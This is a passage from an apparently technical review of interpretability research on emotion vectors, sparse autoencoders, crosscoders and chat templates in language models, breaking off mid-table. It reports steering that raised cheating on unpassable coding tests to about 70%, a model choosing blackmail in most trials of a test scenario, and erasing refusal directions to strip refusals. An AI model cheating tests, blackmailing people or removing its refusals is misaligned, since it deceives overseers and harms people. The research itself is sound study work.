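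But this steering was strong, at half the average size of the activations. When the researchers steered with "blissful" at the same strength and asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about "making someone's day brighter" and no longer mentioned fraud. At a strength of 0.3, it still described the fraud, but as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". Some of the change in Elo scores may therefore come from the model misreading the activities.

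Much weaker steering also affected behavior, which is better evidence that the vectors matter in the Assistant's turns. On programming tasks with tests that the model could not pass legitimately, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of the "desperate" vector increased from −0.1 to +0.1. Steering with "calm" had the opposite effect.

The same vector affected what the Assistant wrote about itself less than what it wrote about someone else. With the "desperate" vector added, the model completed "He feels" with "desperate and hopeless", but when asked how it felt, it answered, "I feel like I'm functional and responsive right now". The matching emotion word became more likely in both settings, but the Assistant's sampled replies about itself showed the emotion less clearly. This may be because post-training gives the assistant persona standard ways of describing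 itself.

### Whose emotion a vector measures

To find out how the model distinguishes the emotions of two speakers in a conversation, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI, assigned each speaker an emotion at random, and labeled the turns "Human" and "Assistant". They extracted four sets of vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion they sorted by and whose words they averaged over.

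| | Averaged over the Human's words | Averaged over the Assistant's words |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | present speaker | other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | other speaker | present speaker |

The two present-speaker sets were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker sets. For example, an angry Human's words gave nearly the same "angry" vector as an angry Assistant's. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have one direction for the current speaker's anger and another for the other speaker's anger, and neither is specific to the Human or the Assistant. The story vectors were more like the present-speaker vectors than the other-speaker vectors.

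The two sets of vectors had nearly the same internal arrangement, so emotions with similar vectors in one set tended to have similar vectors in the other. This resembles the rotation in the toy example. If a user is furious and the Assistant answers calmly, the story-based "angry" vector should have low activation on the Assistant's words, while the other-speaker "angry" vector should have high activation. Someone monitoring only the story-based vectors there could miss the user's anger.

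Steering with the other-speaker vectors also changed how the model responded. After the greeting "Hi, Claude", adding the other-speaker anger vector made the model apologize, and adding the fear vector made it offer reassurance. The present-speaker vectors closest to the other-speaker anger vector were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". These links may partly come from the synthetic dialogues, since the model that wrote them may have been better at writing plausible pairs of emotions than strange ones.

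The story vectors resemble the present-speaker vectors but are not interchangeable with them. On prompts that imply emotions, one set accounted for 66% of the variation in the other, on average. On about 6,300 transcripts generated by the model, the average correlation was 0.65, which corresponds to about 42% of the variation. The agreement therefore seems weaker in more realistic conversations.

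On the implied-emotion prompts, the two sets agreed least for "calm" and "loving". This matters because many of the chat results involve these two emotions. The steering results for "calm" do not depend on the vector's label, but it is less certain that a high value of the story-based "loving" vector means the same thing in a conversation as in a story.

### The same text with and without a chat

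The team replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" to check whether the labels mattered. They presented these dialogues both as plain transcripts and as stories that the Assistant tells at a user's request. Both versions gave vectors highly similar to the originals, with the same separation between the current speaker and the other speaker.

They also presented the stories used for the original vectors as the Assistant's reply to a user who had asked for a story. The resulting vectors were highly similar to those from the stories alone. Since only the surrounding conversation changed, while the model's weights and the stories' words stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the chat format by itself has little effect on the directions that represent emotion in a passage.

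However, the test cannot rule out an offset between the two framings, because the method subtracts the average over all emotions separately in each one. A threshold set on plain stories might therefore still be wrong in chat.

The vectors also come from the words of the stories, so the comparison does not cover the colon after "Assistant". An Assistant telling a story about a frightened child is in a different situation from one answering a frightening message. The speaker experiment is closer to the second case because it uses the Assistant's own emotional replies.

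### The search for a lasting emotional state

The story vectors mostly follow the emotion that matters for the next few words, so they can switch to a character's emotions when the Assistant writes fiction. A person who gets bad news, by contrast, usually stays sad for a while, even when talking about something else.

Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a probe for a more lasting emotional state. They generated conversations, each with an introduction that described one speaker's emotion. The speaker then showed the emotion openly, hid it, talked about a neutral topic, wrote a story with a different emotion, or discussed someone else's feelings. The probe's task was to identify which of 15 emotions the speaker had, using activations from that speaker's turns.

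On conversations held back from training, the probe was right 71% of the time for openly shown emotions and 76% for hidden ones. On neutral topics it was right 39% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when the researchers ran it over a large collection of natural documents, the scores were very low, and even the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotion. They concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of its training data.

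The held-out conversations came from the same process as the training data, so they could not reveal this problem. One possible shortcut is the introduction, which states the speaker's emotion. The model can carry traces of that statement into later turns, but natural documents rarely include one. A lasting state may still exist despite the failure. The researchers suggest that the model might represent it nonlinearly, or recover it from earlier tokens through attention when needed.

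The search did produce vectors for emotions that the context implies but the speaker does not express, which the researchers call emotion deflection vectors. The one for anger responds to lines such as "I am not angry". When users insulted the AI, this vector was active in the Assistant's turn while the story-based "angry" vector was not. The model may therefore still represent something related to anger when the story vector is low. The deflection vectors would make poor detectors on their own, though, because they also respond to some strongly positive messages, which the researchers could not explain.

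### The same vectors before and after post-training

The researchers also read the story vectors at the colon after "Assistant" in the base version of Sonnet 4.5. They compared the base version's values with the post-trained model's on neutral prompts and on emotionally challenging ones, such as a message from a user who has given up friends for the AI. The correlation was 0.83 on the neutral prompts and 0.67 on the challenging ones.

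Post-training raised the values for subdued emotions and lowered those for expressive ones. "Brooding" rose the most, from −0.014 to 0.027, and "spiteful" and "playful" fell the most. These shifts were very similar on the two kinds of prompt (r = 0.90). The replies also became more subdued. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base version wrote that it was flattered, and the post-trained version wrote that the praise made it "a bit uncomfortable".

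Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the Assistant more measured, and the replies support this. But the correlation of 0.90 could also come from an offset at the colon that is unrelated to emotion, since such an offset would raise some vectors' values and lower others' on every prompt.

The comparison also used only vectors from the post-trained model. The team assumed that these had the same meaning in the base model, and did not extract a second set from that model to check whether the directions differed. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the vectors as inherited from pretraining without mentioning this assumption.

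The best evidence for the assumption comes from steering. When the researchers repeated the preference experiment on the base model with the same vectors, the effects of steering again followed the vectors' correlations with preference (r = 0.87, compared with 0.85 after post-training). Refusal directions mostly failed to transfer, but Du and colleagues tested transfer the other way, from the base model to the chat model.

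### Replications in open models

Most replications have tested how the vectors relate to one another. In Sonnet 4.5, the main axis of variation among the vectors correlates with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is (r = 0.81). A second axis correlates with ratings of arousal, or how intense an emotion is (r = 0.66).

Hollowell found a similar arrangement in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, with a correlation of 0.72 for valence. The correlation for arousal was 0.67, but it depended on using all 171 emotions and the later layers, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. This model has had no post-training, so the arrangement can appear without assistant training. However, the correlation with valence was already 0.48 in the model's initial vectors for individual tokens, before any layer had added context, so this is a fairly easy test to pass.

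The choice of stories also affects the vectors. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open chat models on stories written by each model. Valence appeared clearly with both sets of stories, but the correlation with arousal reached 0.45 with one set and at most 0.21 with the other. What a vector measures may therefore depend partly on how a particular model writes about emotions.

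*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) applied the recipe to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and is the clearest replication involving user messages. For nine of the twelve messages that imply an emotion, the vector for the intended emotion had the highest value of the twelve tested. Hong read the last token of each input but does not specify whether it was the user's last word or the end of an assistant header, so we can learn little about the header from this result. The link with preference also replicated, with 139 of the 171 vectors having a correlation with Elo scores above 0.3 or below -0.3.

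Steering Llama had the opposite effect from steering Claude. Vectors that correlated positively with preference lowered the steered activities' scores (r = −0.962). Hong suggests that positive emotions made Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly. The choice of layer may be a simpler explanation. In Sonnet 4.5, steering changed preferences strongly only in the middle layers, whereas Hong steered at a single layer two-thirds of the way through Llama. The effects were also tiny, between about −5 and +1 Elo points, compared with hundreds in Claude. The reversed sign is therefore weak evidence that the vectors mean something different in Llama.

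*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's chat model Gemma-4-31B-it, compared 5,000 samples of general text with 5,000 chatbot conversations. The emotion vectors' average values were almost the same in both, with "reflective", "lonely" and "desperate" at the top. This suggests that moving to conversational content shifts the averages little. But the average general text and the average chat are unlikely to both be mainly about loneliness and despair, so the averages probably include a component unrelated to emotion. They also do not show whether the vectors can distinguish a lonely user from a happy one.

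The same project tried steering in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone. The model chose blackmail in 86% of trials without steering, 91% with the "calm" vector subtracted, and 82% with it added. These rates fall in the same order as Claude's, but with 100 trials per condition, the differences could be due to chance.

### What a single closed model can establish

Results from one model are enough to establish that vectors from stories can work in an assistant's conversations, but not how common this is. The replications do not repeat the speaker and framing experiments, which are the most relevant to the chat format. Outsiders cannot rerun those experiments on Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic has not released its weights. The team also extracted the vectors from stories that Sonnet 4.5 wrote, so the results may partly depend on that model's conventions for describing emotion.

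Researchers also disagree about what the vectors represent. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that they may track situations that people describe in emotional language. Stories about desperate characters, for example, often involve people running out of options. In some cases, steering with the "desperate" vector made Sonnet 4.5 cheat without any sign of desperation in its text. Sofroniew and colleagues think an emotion representation affected the model's behavior without showing in its text, while Peiris takes the result as a sign that the vector represents a situation.

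The researchers checked that steering does not bring in events from the stories. When they asked a steered model what had just happened, its answer still reflected that the conversation had only begun. But the vector could still represent something more abstract than those events, such as having few options left. A transfer test could not settle this, because a vector for that situation could work equally well in stories and in chat and still be mislabeled.

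Peiris also cites the documentation for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which the emotion vectors' values on preferred tasks correlated with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) but had no consistent relationship with valence. In Sonnet 4.5, the vectors associated with preferred activities were mainly those for pleasant emotions, and high arousal counted slightly against an activity. The experiments may not be directly comparable, but the difference is a reason to recheck the link between emotion vectors and preference in each new model.

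With open models, researchers could extract emotion vectors from both a base model and its own chat version, using the same stories, and measure the angles between them. Hollowell could not do this because the only base model in the study came from a different family, and leaves the comparison to future work.

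## Feature dictionaries trained on web text and applied to chat

Unlike truth probes and emotion vectors, the feature dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Training one takes hundreds of millions of tokens or more, so rather than repeat this for every chat model, researchers often train a dictionary once on a base model reading web text and then use it on conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, OpenAI researchers used a dictionary from GPT-4o's base model to find persona features in its chat versions.

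A feature dictionary trained on web text works on chat only if it has features for what matters in a conversation and those features still fire on the inputs their labels describe.

### Early transfer results

In 2024, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and their co-authors tested dictionaries from base models on the matching chat models. They replaced the chat model's activations at a middle layer with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much this worsened next-token prediction. In Mistral-7B, a dictionary trained on the base model raised the prediction loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for one trained on the chat model. Transfer failed in the first version of Gemma 2B, where post-training had changed the weights more than usual. It also failed on a few tokens with very large activations, such as the beginning-of-text marker. The researchers excluded those tokens from these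 figures.

The paper interprets its results as a sign that base and chat models usually have very similar activations. But its main test used web text without a chat template, so the test mostly showed that a dictionary can still work when the model's weights change.

Later that year, the team found that a dictionary's training data can matter more (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*). They trained two dictionaries on the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using 400 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other using the same amount of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real chatbot conversations. All the text was in Qwen's chat template, with each Pile document presented as a user's message, so only the content differed.

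On conversations, the web dictionary explained 75% of the variance in the activations and the chat dictionary explained 81%. The gap was much wider for refusal. The researchers computed the chat model's refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, then tried to rebuild it from a small number of dictionary features. They needed more than 32 features from the web dictionary to rebuild it better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did.

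That chat feature fired on template markers at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The most similar feature in the web dictionary often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seems to represent any mention of harm. The researchers suggest that the features differ because web text often mentions harmful things but rarely contains requests for help with them. A dictionary with only 32,768 features is therefore unlikely to include one for such requests.

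They also trained dictionaries on the base version of the same model. A base-model dictionary trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than a chat-model dictionary trained on web text. So for refusal, the text used to train the dictionary mattered more than whether it was trained on the base or chat model.

The team trained only one dictionary per condition, on one very small model. Chance can strongly affect which features a dictionary learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports a case in which dictionaries for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features. A dictionary may therefore lack a feature by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the refusal result, because the conversation-trained dictionaries from both the base model and the chat model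 outperformed the chat model's web-trained dictionary.

### Separating content from weights

Galichin and colleagues measured the effects of content and weights separately in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained dictionaries on the base models with two billion tokens of web text, at layers about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through each model. Their main measure, the unexplained variance, compares the error in the rebuilt activations ĥ with the spread of the real activations h around their average h̄:

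unexplained variance = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always returns the average activation scores 1.

When the base model read chatbot conversations instead of web text, the unexplained variance rose by about 5%. Replacing the base model with the chat model, on the same conversations, added another 2 to 3%. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Content again had a larger effect than weights, but the 5% may include an effect of the chat template, because the paper does not describe how the conversations were formatted.

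Dictionaries trained on the chat models with conversations did about 9% better than the transferred ones, even though they had only a quarter as much training data. The gap might be larger with equal amounts of data.

In the Qwen models, the unexplained variance barely changed in any condition. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data, which would make the base and chat versions more alike. Their explanation accounts better for the small effect of changing the weights than for the small effect of changing the content, because the Qwen dictionaries were still trained only on web text. If the explanation is right, how well a dictionary transfers depends partly on choices developers make before post-training, such as including instruction data in midtraining, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3.

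### Old features on new inputs

Galichin and colleagues argue that similar activations cannot fully explain why dictionaries trained on base models work on chat models. They ran the base and chat versions of each model on the same 10 million tokens of web text, and calculated two ratios for the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Those tokens made up about 13% of the total at the early and late layers, and 17% at the middle ones.

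The explained ratio compares the dictionary's error on the chat model's activation with the distance between the two models' activations, each averaged over tokens:

explained ratio = ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² / ‖h_chat − h_base‖²

The value ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Any value below 1 means that the rebuilt activation is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation is, so the dictionary captures some of what post-training changed.

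The intersection ratio measures how many of the same features fire in both models:

intersection ratio = (features active in both models) / (features active in at least one)

The overlap between the two models' active features, measured as the number shared divided by the number active in either model, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, this means they shared between 18 and 67. Galichin and colleagues interpret the two results together as feature drift, in which the chat model builds its activations from the base model's features but uses different ones on the same text.

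Both ratios come from running the two models on identical tokens of plain web text, so they measure an effect of the weights, not of a chat template.

The explained ratio is also an easy test to pass. If two activations of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20% of their squared length, so any dictionary with a smaller error than that would score below 1. Selecting tokens where the models differ also makes a low intersection ratio more likely. At the remaining 83 to 87% of tokens, the similarity of the activations may be a sufficient explanation.

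The researchers then used requests to study refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They calculated the refusal direction in the chat model and searched the base model's dictionary for features that fired more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They ran this search separately on the chat model's activations and the base model's. They took the top 64 features from each list and combined their decoder vectors to match the refusal direction as closely as possible.

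The features chosen from the chat model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for those chosen from the base model's. Only five features were in both sets. Erasing the direction rebuilt from the chat-selected features removed most of the chat model's refusals, and adding it made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests it was tested on. The direction rebuilt from the base-selected features had much weaker effects.

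This is good evidence that the chat model's refusals rely partly on features that a dictionary of the base model already contains. But a cosine of 0.51 leaves about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. The unexplained part may be spread over many weaker features, or it may lie along directions that the base model never used. The lists could also differ because of the template rather than the weights, since only the chat model's prompts had one.

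### How an average can hide a missing concept

A dictionary can reconstruct chat activations well on average and still lose the one concept a researcher needs. Suppose one token in 200 comes just before a refusal, and the refusal direction accounts for 10% of the variance at those tokens. If variance is similar at every token, a dictionary that lost this direction completely would explain only 0.05 percentage points less of the total variance, a difference too small to notice in a table of results.

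In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) took dictionaries for the Gemma-2-2B base model from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, and trained them further on LMSYS-Chat-1M. When they rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction, its cosine similarity with the true direction was 0.86 using the original dictionaries and 0.98 using the chat-tuned ones.

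They also measured the chat model's prediction loss with each dictionary in place. The table gives the results for layer 15, where they had found the best refusal direction.

| Text | Loss without a dictionary | With the base dictionary | With the chat-tuned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, no template | 2.859 | 2.987 | 2.934 |
| Harmful requests, with template | 5.646 | 5.365 | 5.625 |
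| The model's own replies | 0.299 | 0.445 | 0.321 |

On the model's own replies, the base dictionary raised the loss by 0.146 and the chat-tuned one by 0.022. This difference is hard to see in the measure researchers usually report, which is the share of the loss that a dictionary recovers compared with setting all the activations to zero. Setting them to zero raises the loss so much that both dictionaries score highly, at 98% and 100%.

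On harmful requests, the model's loss is lower with the base dictionary than without it. This apparent improvement probably occurs because post-training often teaches a chat model to predict only the assistant's words, so the loss on the user's words is a poor measure of whether the activations are intact.

The cosine of 0.86 is much higher than the 0.51 that Galichin and colleagues found in the same model. The two studies used different dictionaries, but the main reason is probably that Galichin and colleagues used only 64 features, while Yeo and colleagues used the whole dictionary. Refusal therefore seems to be largely present in a base model's dictionary but spread over many features, which is enough to rebuild the direction but inconvenient for monitoring refusal with a single feature.

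The average score can also be low when a feature is still useful. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) applied a dictionary from the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to the chat version. The dictionary was made for the output of the final layer, and it explained only 50% of the variance at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. An earlier check had given 82% using activations from four layers before the final one, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the dictionary was applied to the right layer.

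The refusals in this study were admissions that the model did not know a fact, and nearly all began with "As of my knowledge cutoff". One feature fired on every refusal and on 49% of the wrong answers. Kazei added this feature's direction to the model's activations on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. At a high enough strength, the most likely first word for all 30 questions became a typical refusal opening, such as "As".

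However, the model refused in only about 30% of the resulting responses and answered in the rest. When Kazei simply forced the first word to be "As", the model refused in 37%. The feature therefore seems to control the opening word rather than the decision to refuse. It is also an easy case for transfer, because a direction at the final layer can raise a word's probability directly.

Another feature, much like the hypothetical apology feature described earlier, had a direction that favors words such as "Sorry" and "Oops". It fired on 97% of the refusals, although the model never used those words in them. Adding the feature's direction in 60 attempts produced no responses that opened with such words. Without the same measurement in the base model, we cannot tell whether post-training changed when the feature fires.

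Kazei found no feature that marked wrong answers in general. Since the dictionary misses half of the variance, this is weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

It is also unclear why the dictionary explained so little, because the study had no dictionary trained on the chat model for comparison. The final layer may be part of the reason. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested dictionaries trained on the base and chat versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. When inserted into the chat version, the two kinds of dictionary worked about equally well at five of the six layers tested, but they had clearly different effects on the model's loss at the deepest one. A dictionary that works well at a middle layer may therefore not work well at the last.

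### Features that seem to exist only in the chat model

A base model's dictionary can describe a chat model only in terms of features it learned from the base model, so it cannot reveal a concept that post-training added. To look for added concepts, researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. A crosscoder reads both models' activations for the same token and produces a single list of feature strengths, f_1, f_2 and so on. Each feature j has two decoder vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

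rebuilt h_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

rebuilt h_chat = Σ f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

Researchers call a feature chat-only if its base vector is close to zero and its chat vector is not. The first crosscoders contained many of these features, which looked like concepts the model had learned in post-training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many chat-only features are products of the training method. The original method keeps the list of strengths sparse by adding a penalty for each feature:

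penalty = f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

If a concept is present but weak in the base model, a small base vector may increase the penalty by more than it reduces the error. Training then shrinks the vector to zero, and the concept appears to exist only in the chat model.

The penalty is also the same whether the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one feature or splits it into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. Suppose a concept has a strength of 2 and a vector of length 1 in each model. The penalty for a single shared feature is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The total penalty for a chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same strength is 2 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0), which is also 4. The researchers did find pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

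They dropped the penalty and kept only the strongest features across a batch of text, an average of about 100 per token. This removes the pressure to shrink a weak base vector, and splitting a concept now uses two of the limited places instead of one. They compared the two methods on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web text and conversations. For each chat-only feature, they checked whether it could help explain the base model's activations. Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed this check, while most of the new crosscoder's passed.

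Many of the remaining features clearly relate to the assistant's work. One fires when the user states something false, and another when the user asks about the model's own experiences and feelings. Others respond to requests for a summary or for an answer of a certain length. Several refusal features have different triggers. One fires on a request for dangerous instructions but not on a remark expressing dislike of a nationality, and another does the reverse.

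To test whether such features matter, Minder and colleagues gave the later layers of the chat model the base model's activations, with some of the features added. They split the new crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-specific features into a more specific half and a less specific one. Near the start of the reply, adding the more specific half reduced the difference from the chat model's normal output by 50%, while adding the less specific half reduced it by 6%.

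The chat template plays a large part in these results. About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on template tokens, and for 67% of them, template tokens account for at least a third of activations. In another test, the researchers used the chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This brought the output at least as close to the chat model's normal output as adding the more specific half of the features did. Yeo and colleagues likewise found that refusal features in Gemma and Llama are most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt.

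A researcher who examines only the user's words could miss much of what post-training changed. But some of the difference at the template tokens may have little to do with concepts. If the base model has hardly learned to process these tokens, its activations there would differ from the chat model's even if both models represented every concept the same way.

Chat-only features need not contradict the drift account, in which the chat model reuses old features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that fires on new inputs. The strength f_j is the same for both models, so a feature cannot be on in one and off in the other at the same token. Suppose the base model uses an apology direction for letters, and post-training makes the same direction active at the assistant header. Only the chat model's activation contains the direction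 at the header, so the crosscoder may represent it there with a chat-only feature even though the base model already had the direction.

The two approaches are therefore compatible. Post-training may reuse some features and add others. To tell whether a chat-only feature was reused or added, researchers would have to check whether the base model uses that feature's direction on other text.

### Dictionaries retrained on conversations

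If a dictionary lacks chat concepts because it has seen too little chat, training it on conversations should help. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Harmful requests still counted as harmful when they were disguised by a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past the model's refusals.

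Google trained its original Gemma Scope dictionaries for this chat model on the model's own activations, but the text was pretraining data formatted as user prompts, without any model replies. The dictionaries therefore matched the model's weights and chat template, but their training text lacked chat content, as did the text for the web dictionary that Kissane and colleagues had trained for Qwen. The DeepMind team tried training new dictionaries entirely on chat data and fine-tuning existing ones on it. Both approaches improved the features as detectors by about the same amount.

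A simple linear probe on the model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.999, even on new datasets with jailbreaks it had not seen in training. The best single dictionary feature did worse, and fine-tuning the dictionary on chat closed only about half of the gap. Combinations of around 20 features fit the training data but did worse than the probe on the new datasets.

Some of the information was missing from the rebuilt activations. A probe trained on activations rebuilt by the original dictionary scored 0.048 lower on the new datasets than a probe trained on the real activations. With a dictionary fine-tuned on chat, the gap was 0.039, so fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the loss. It did make single features much better detectors, and its main benefit seems to have been concentrating information about harmful intent in fewer features.

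Smith and colleagues recommend training a dictionary on pretraining data and then fine-tuning it on some chat data, because this is the easiest method and no other did clearly better. But the linear probe used less compute and was more accurate, which contributed to the team's decision to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

Yeo and colleagues had a more favorable result with dictionaries trained on base models. They used plainly worded requests to train one classifier on the strengths of a few refusal features and another on the full activations. They then tested both on a mixture of plainly worded harmful requests and reworded ones that had got past the model's refusals. In Gemma-2-2B, the feature classifier scored 0.86 and the full-activation classifier scored 0.68. But the test counted a harmful request as harmless if the model had failed to refuse it, so the labels tracked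 refusal more closely than harm. The full-activation classifier lost points mostly for labeling disguised requests as harmful, which is what DeepMind's probe was supposed to do.

Features can also fail to transfer when there is no shift from web text to chat. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested Gemma 2 features that indicate whether a question can be answered, and they performed inconsistently on new sets of questions. So when a feature fails in a conversation, the chat format may not be the cause.

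## Switching the chat template on and off, and its effect on steering

Much of the difference that crosscoders find between base and chat models occurs at the chat template's own tokens. The most direct way to learn what those tokens do is to give one chat model the same request with and without the template, so that any systematic difference in its behavior comes from the template.

Even this test can change more than the markers, because switching the template on or off may also add or remove a default system message. Once the model starts writing, its replies with and without the template contain different words, which also affect its activations.

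Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, used this design to study how chat models talk about themselves.

### Disclaimers and claims of feeling

The study covers eight pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Maczan ran each base model on plain text, and each chat model both on plain text and with its chat template. The 40 prompts were divided equally among four kinds: questions about the model itself, unusual requests such as explaining itself to aliens, open invitations to write anything, and ordinary factual questions. Each model generated ten samples per prompt in each format, for a total of 9,600 texts.

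A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, marked whether each text contained a disclaimer ("I'm just a language model") or experiential talk ("I feel", "I wonder"). It also scored each text's self-reference from 0 to 2. Maczan labeled 87 texts by hand and agreed perfectly with the judge on disclaimers (κ = 1.00, where κ measures agreement beyond chance) and closely on self-reference (κ = 0.88). Maczan reports no κ for experiential talk, which is probably harder to judge.

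The table shows the averages for questions about the model itself.

| | Base model | Chat model, no template | Chat model, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Experiential talk | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Self-reference (0 to 2) | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |

The template raised the disclaimer rate and lowered the rate of experiential talk in all eight chat models. For example, Gemma 2 9B was asked what it feels like to be itself. With the template, it replied that it had no feelings, but without the template it wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me".

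Post-training increases disclaimers by 24 percentage points without the template, and the template adds another 17. Post-training also raises experiential talk by 9.5 points, but the template lowers it by 14. A researcher who compared only the base models with the templated chat models would see a drop from 5.5% to 1% and might conclude that post-training alone suppresses such talk. The study did not test base models with the template, so it cannot show whether the template would have the same effect without post-training.

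The template may raise disclaimers partly by making the model talk about itself more. When Maczan switched it on, the disclaimer rate rose by 47% and the self-reference score by 50%, although the score is too rough to compare the two increases exactly. More self-reference does not explain the change in experiential talk, which fell. The template also led models to mention themselves unasked. When they were invited to write anything, it raised the self-reference score from 0.09 to 0.63, while the score on factual questions stayed near zero.

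Maczan concludes that researchers should not take a model's descriptions of itself literally, because the same weights produce different descriptions in different formats. This applies equally to the disclaimers and the claims of feeling.

### Markers, labels and layout

Maczan switched the whole template at once, so the results do not show which part of it matters. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) had already compared the full template with three reduced versions to study how varied a chat model's answers are. One version replaced the markers with meaningless ones, another kept only the plain words "user" and "assistant", and the third contained only the instruction.

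Across five models and nine tasks, the bare instruction gave more varied answers than the full template in 41 of 45 comparisons. Replacing the markers or keeping only the plain labels recovered just part of the lost variety. A dialogue layout therefore affects a chat model even without special tokens. If disclaimers work the same way, the two plain labels might bring some of them back, but Maczan did not test this.

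*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) describes a similar effect in fourteen models. For the prompt "Write a metaphor about time," most answers with the chat template compared time to a river or a weaver. Answers without the template also compared it to mirrors, architects and currencies.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking from writing style as well as from role tags, so removing the tags still leaves some clues about whose turn it is.

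Removing the template also puts a chat model in a format that its fine-tuning did not prepare it for, so the untemplated model is not a purer view of its weights. The change can help or hurt, depending on the task. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on templated conversations. When they removed the template, the share of grade-school math problems it solved fell from 39% to 24%, but its score on a coding test rose from 16% to 30%.

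### Activations between the base model and the templated model

Maczan looked for the effect inside the models by averaging their middle-layer activations on the self-reference prompts, which gave one point for each model and condition. On a line from the base model (0) to the chat model with the template (1), the chat model without the template fell between the two in all eight cases, at 0.38 on average.

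Maczan treats this only as supporting evidence, because the line reflects everything that differs between its two ends, not just the disclaimers. In the behavioral results, the untemplated disclaimer rate is at (36 − 12)/(53 − 12) = 0.59 on the same scale, and the rate of experiential talk is at (15 − 5.5)/(1 − 5.5) = −2.1, outside the two ends. The 0.38 therefore doesn't measure the rate of disclaimers or of experiential talk. It is also only a position along the line, so it doesn't show how far the point is from the line.

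Linear probes on the same layer could detect both ways of talking, with average AUROCs of 0.82 for disclaimers and 0.81 for experiential talk.

### Restoring the disclaimers by steering

The steering experiments test whether this information affects what the model writes. Maczan used the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with their chat templates on. For each model, the disclaimer direction was the average middle-layer activation when the model was disclaiming minus the average when it was not. Maczan then steered the model with this vector at the same layer for every token it generated.

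The next table shows how the strength affected the three models' pooled results with the template on. Without steering, the disclaimer rate was 0.54.

| Strength α | Disclaimers, direction added | Disclaimers, direction subtracted | Broken texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 15% |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Maczan chose α = 2, which had the largest effect while keeping broken texts below 1%, and argues that this choice is not delicate because α = 1 is too weak. But the useful range looks narrow, since the vector has almost no effect at α = 1 and breaks about one text in seven at α = 3.

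At α = 2, the disclaimer rates for each model were as follows.

| Model | No template: unsteered | No template: added | Template: unsteered | Template: added | Template: subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
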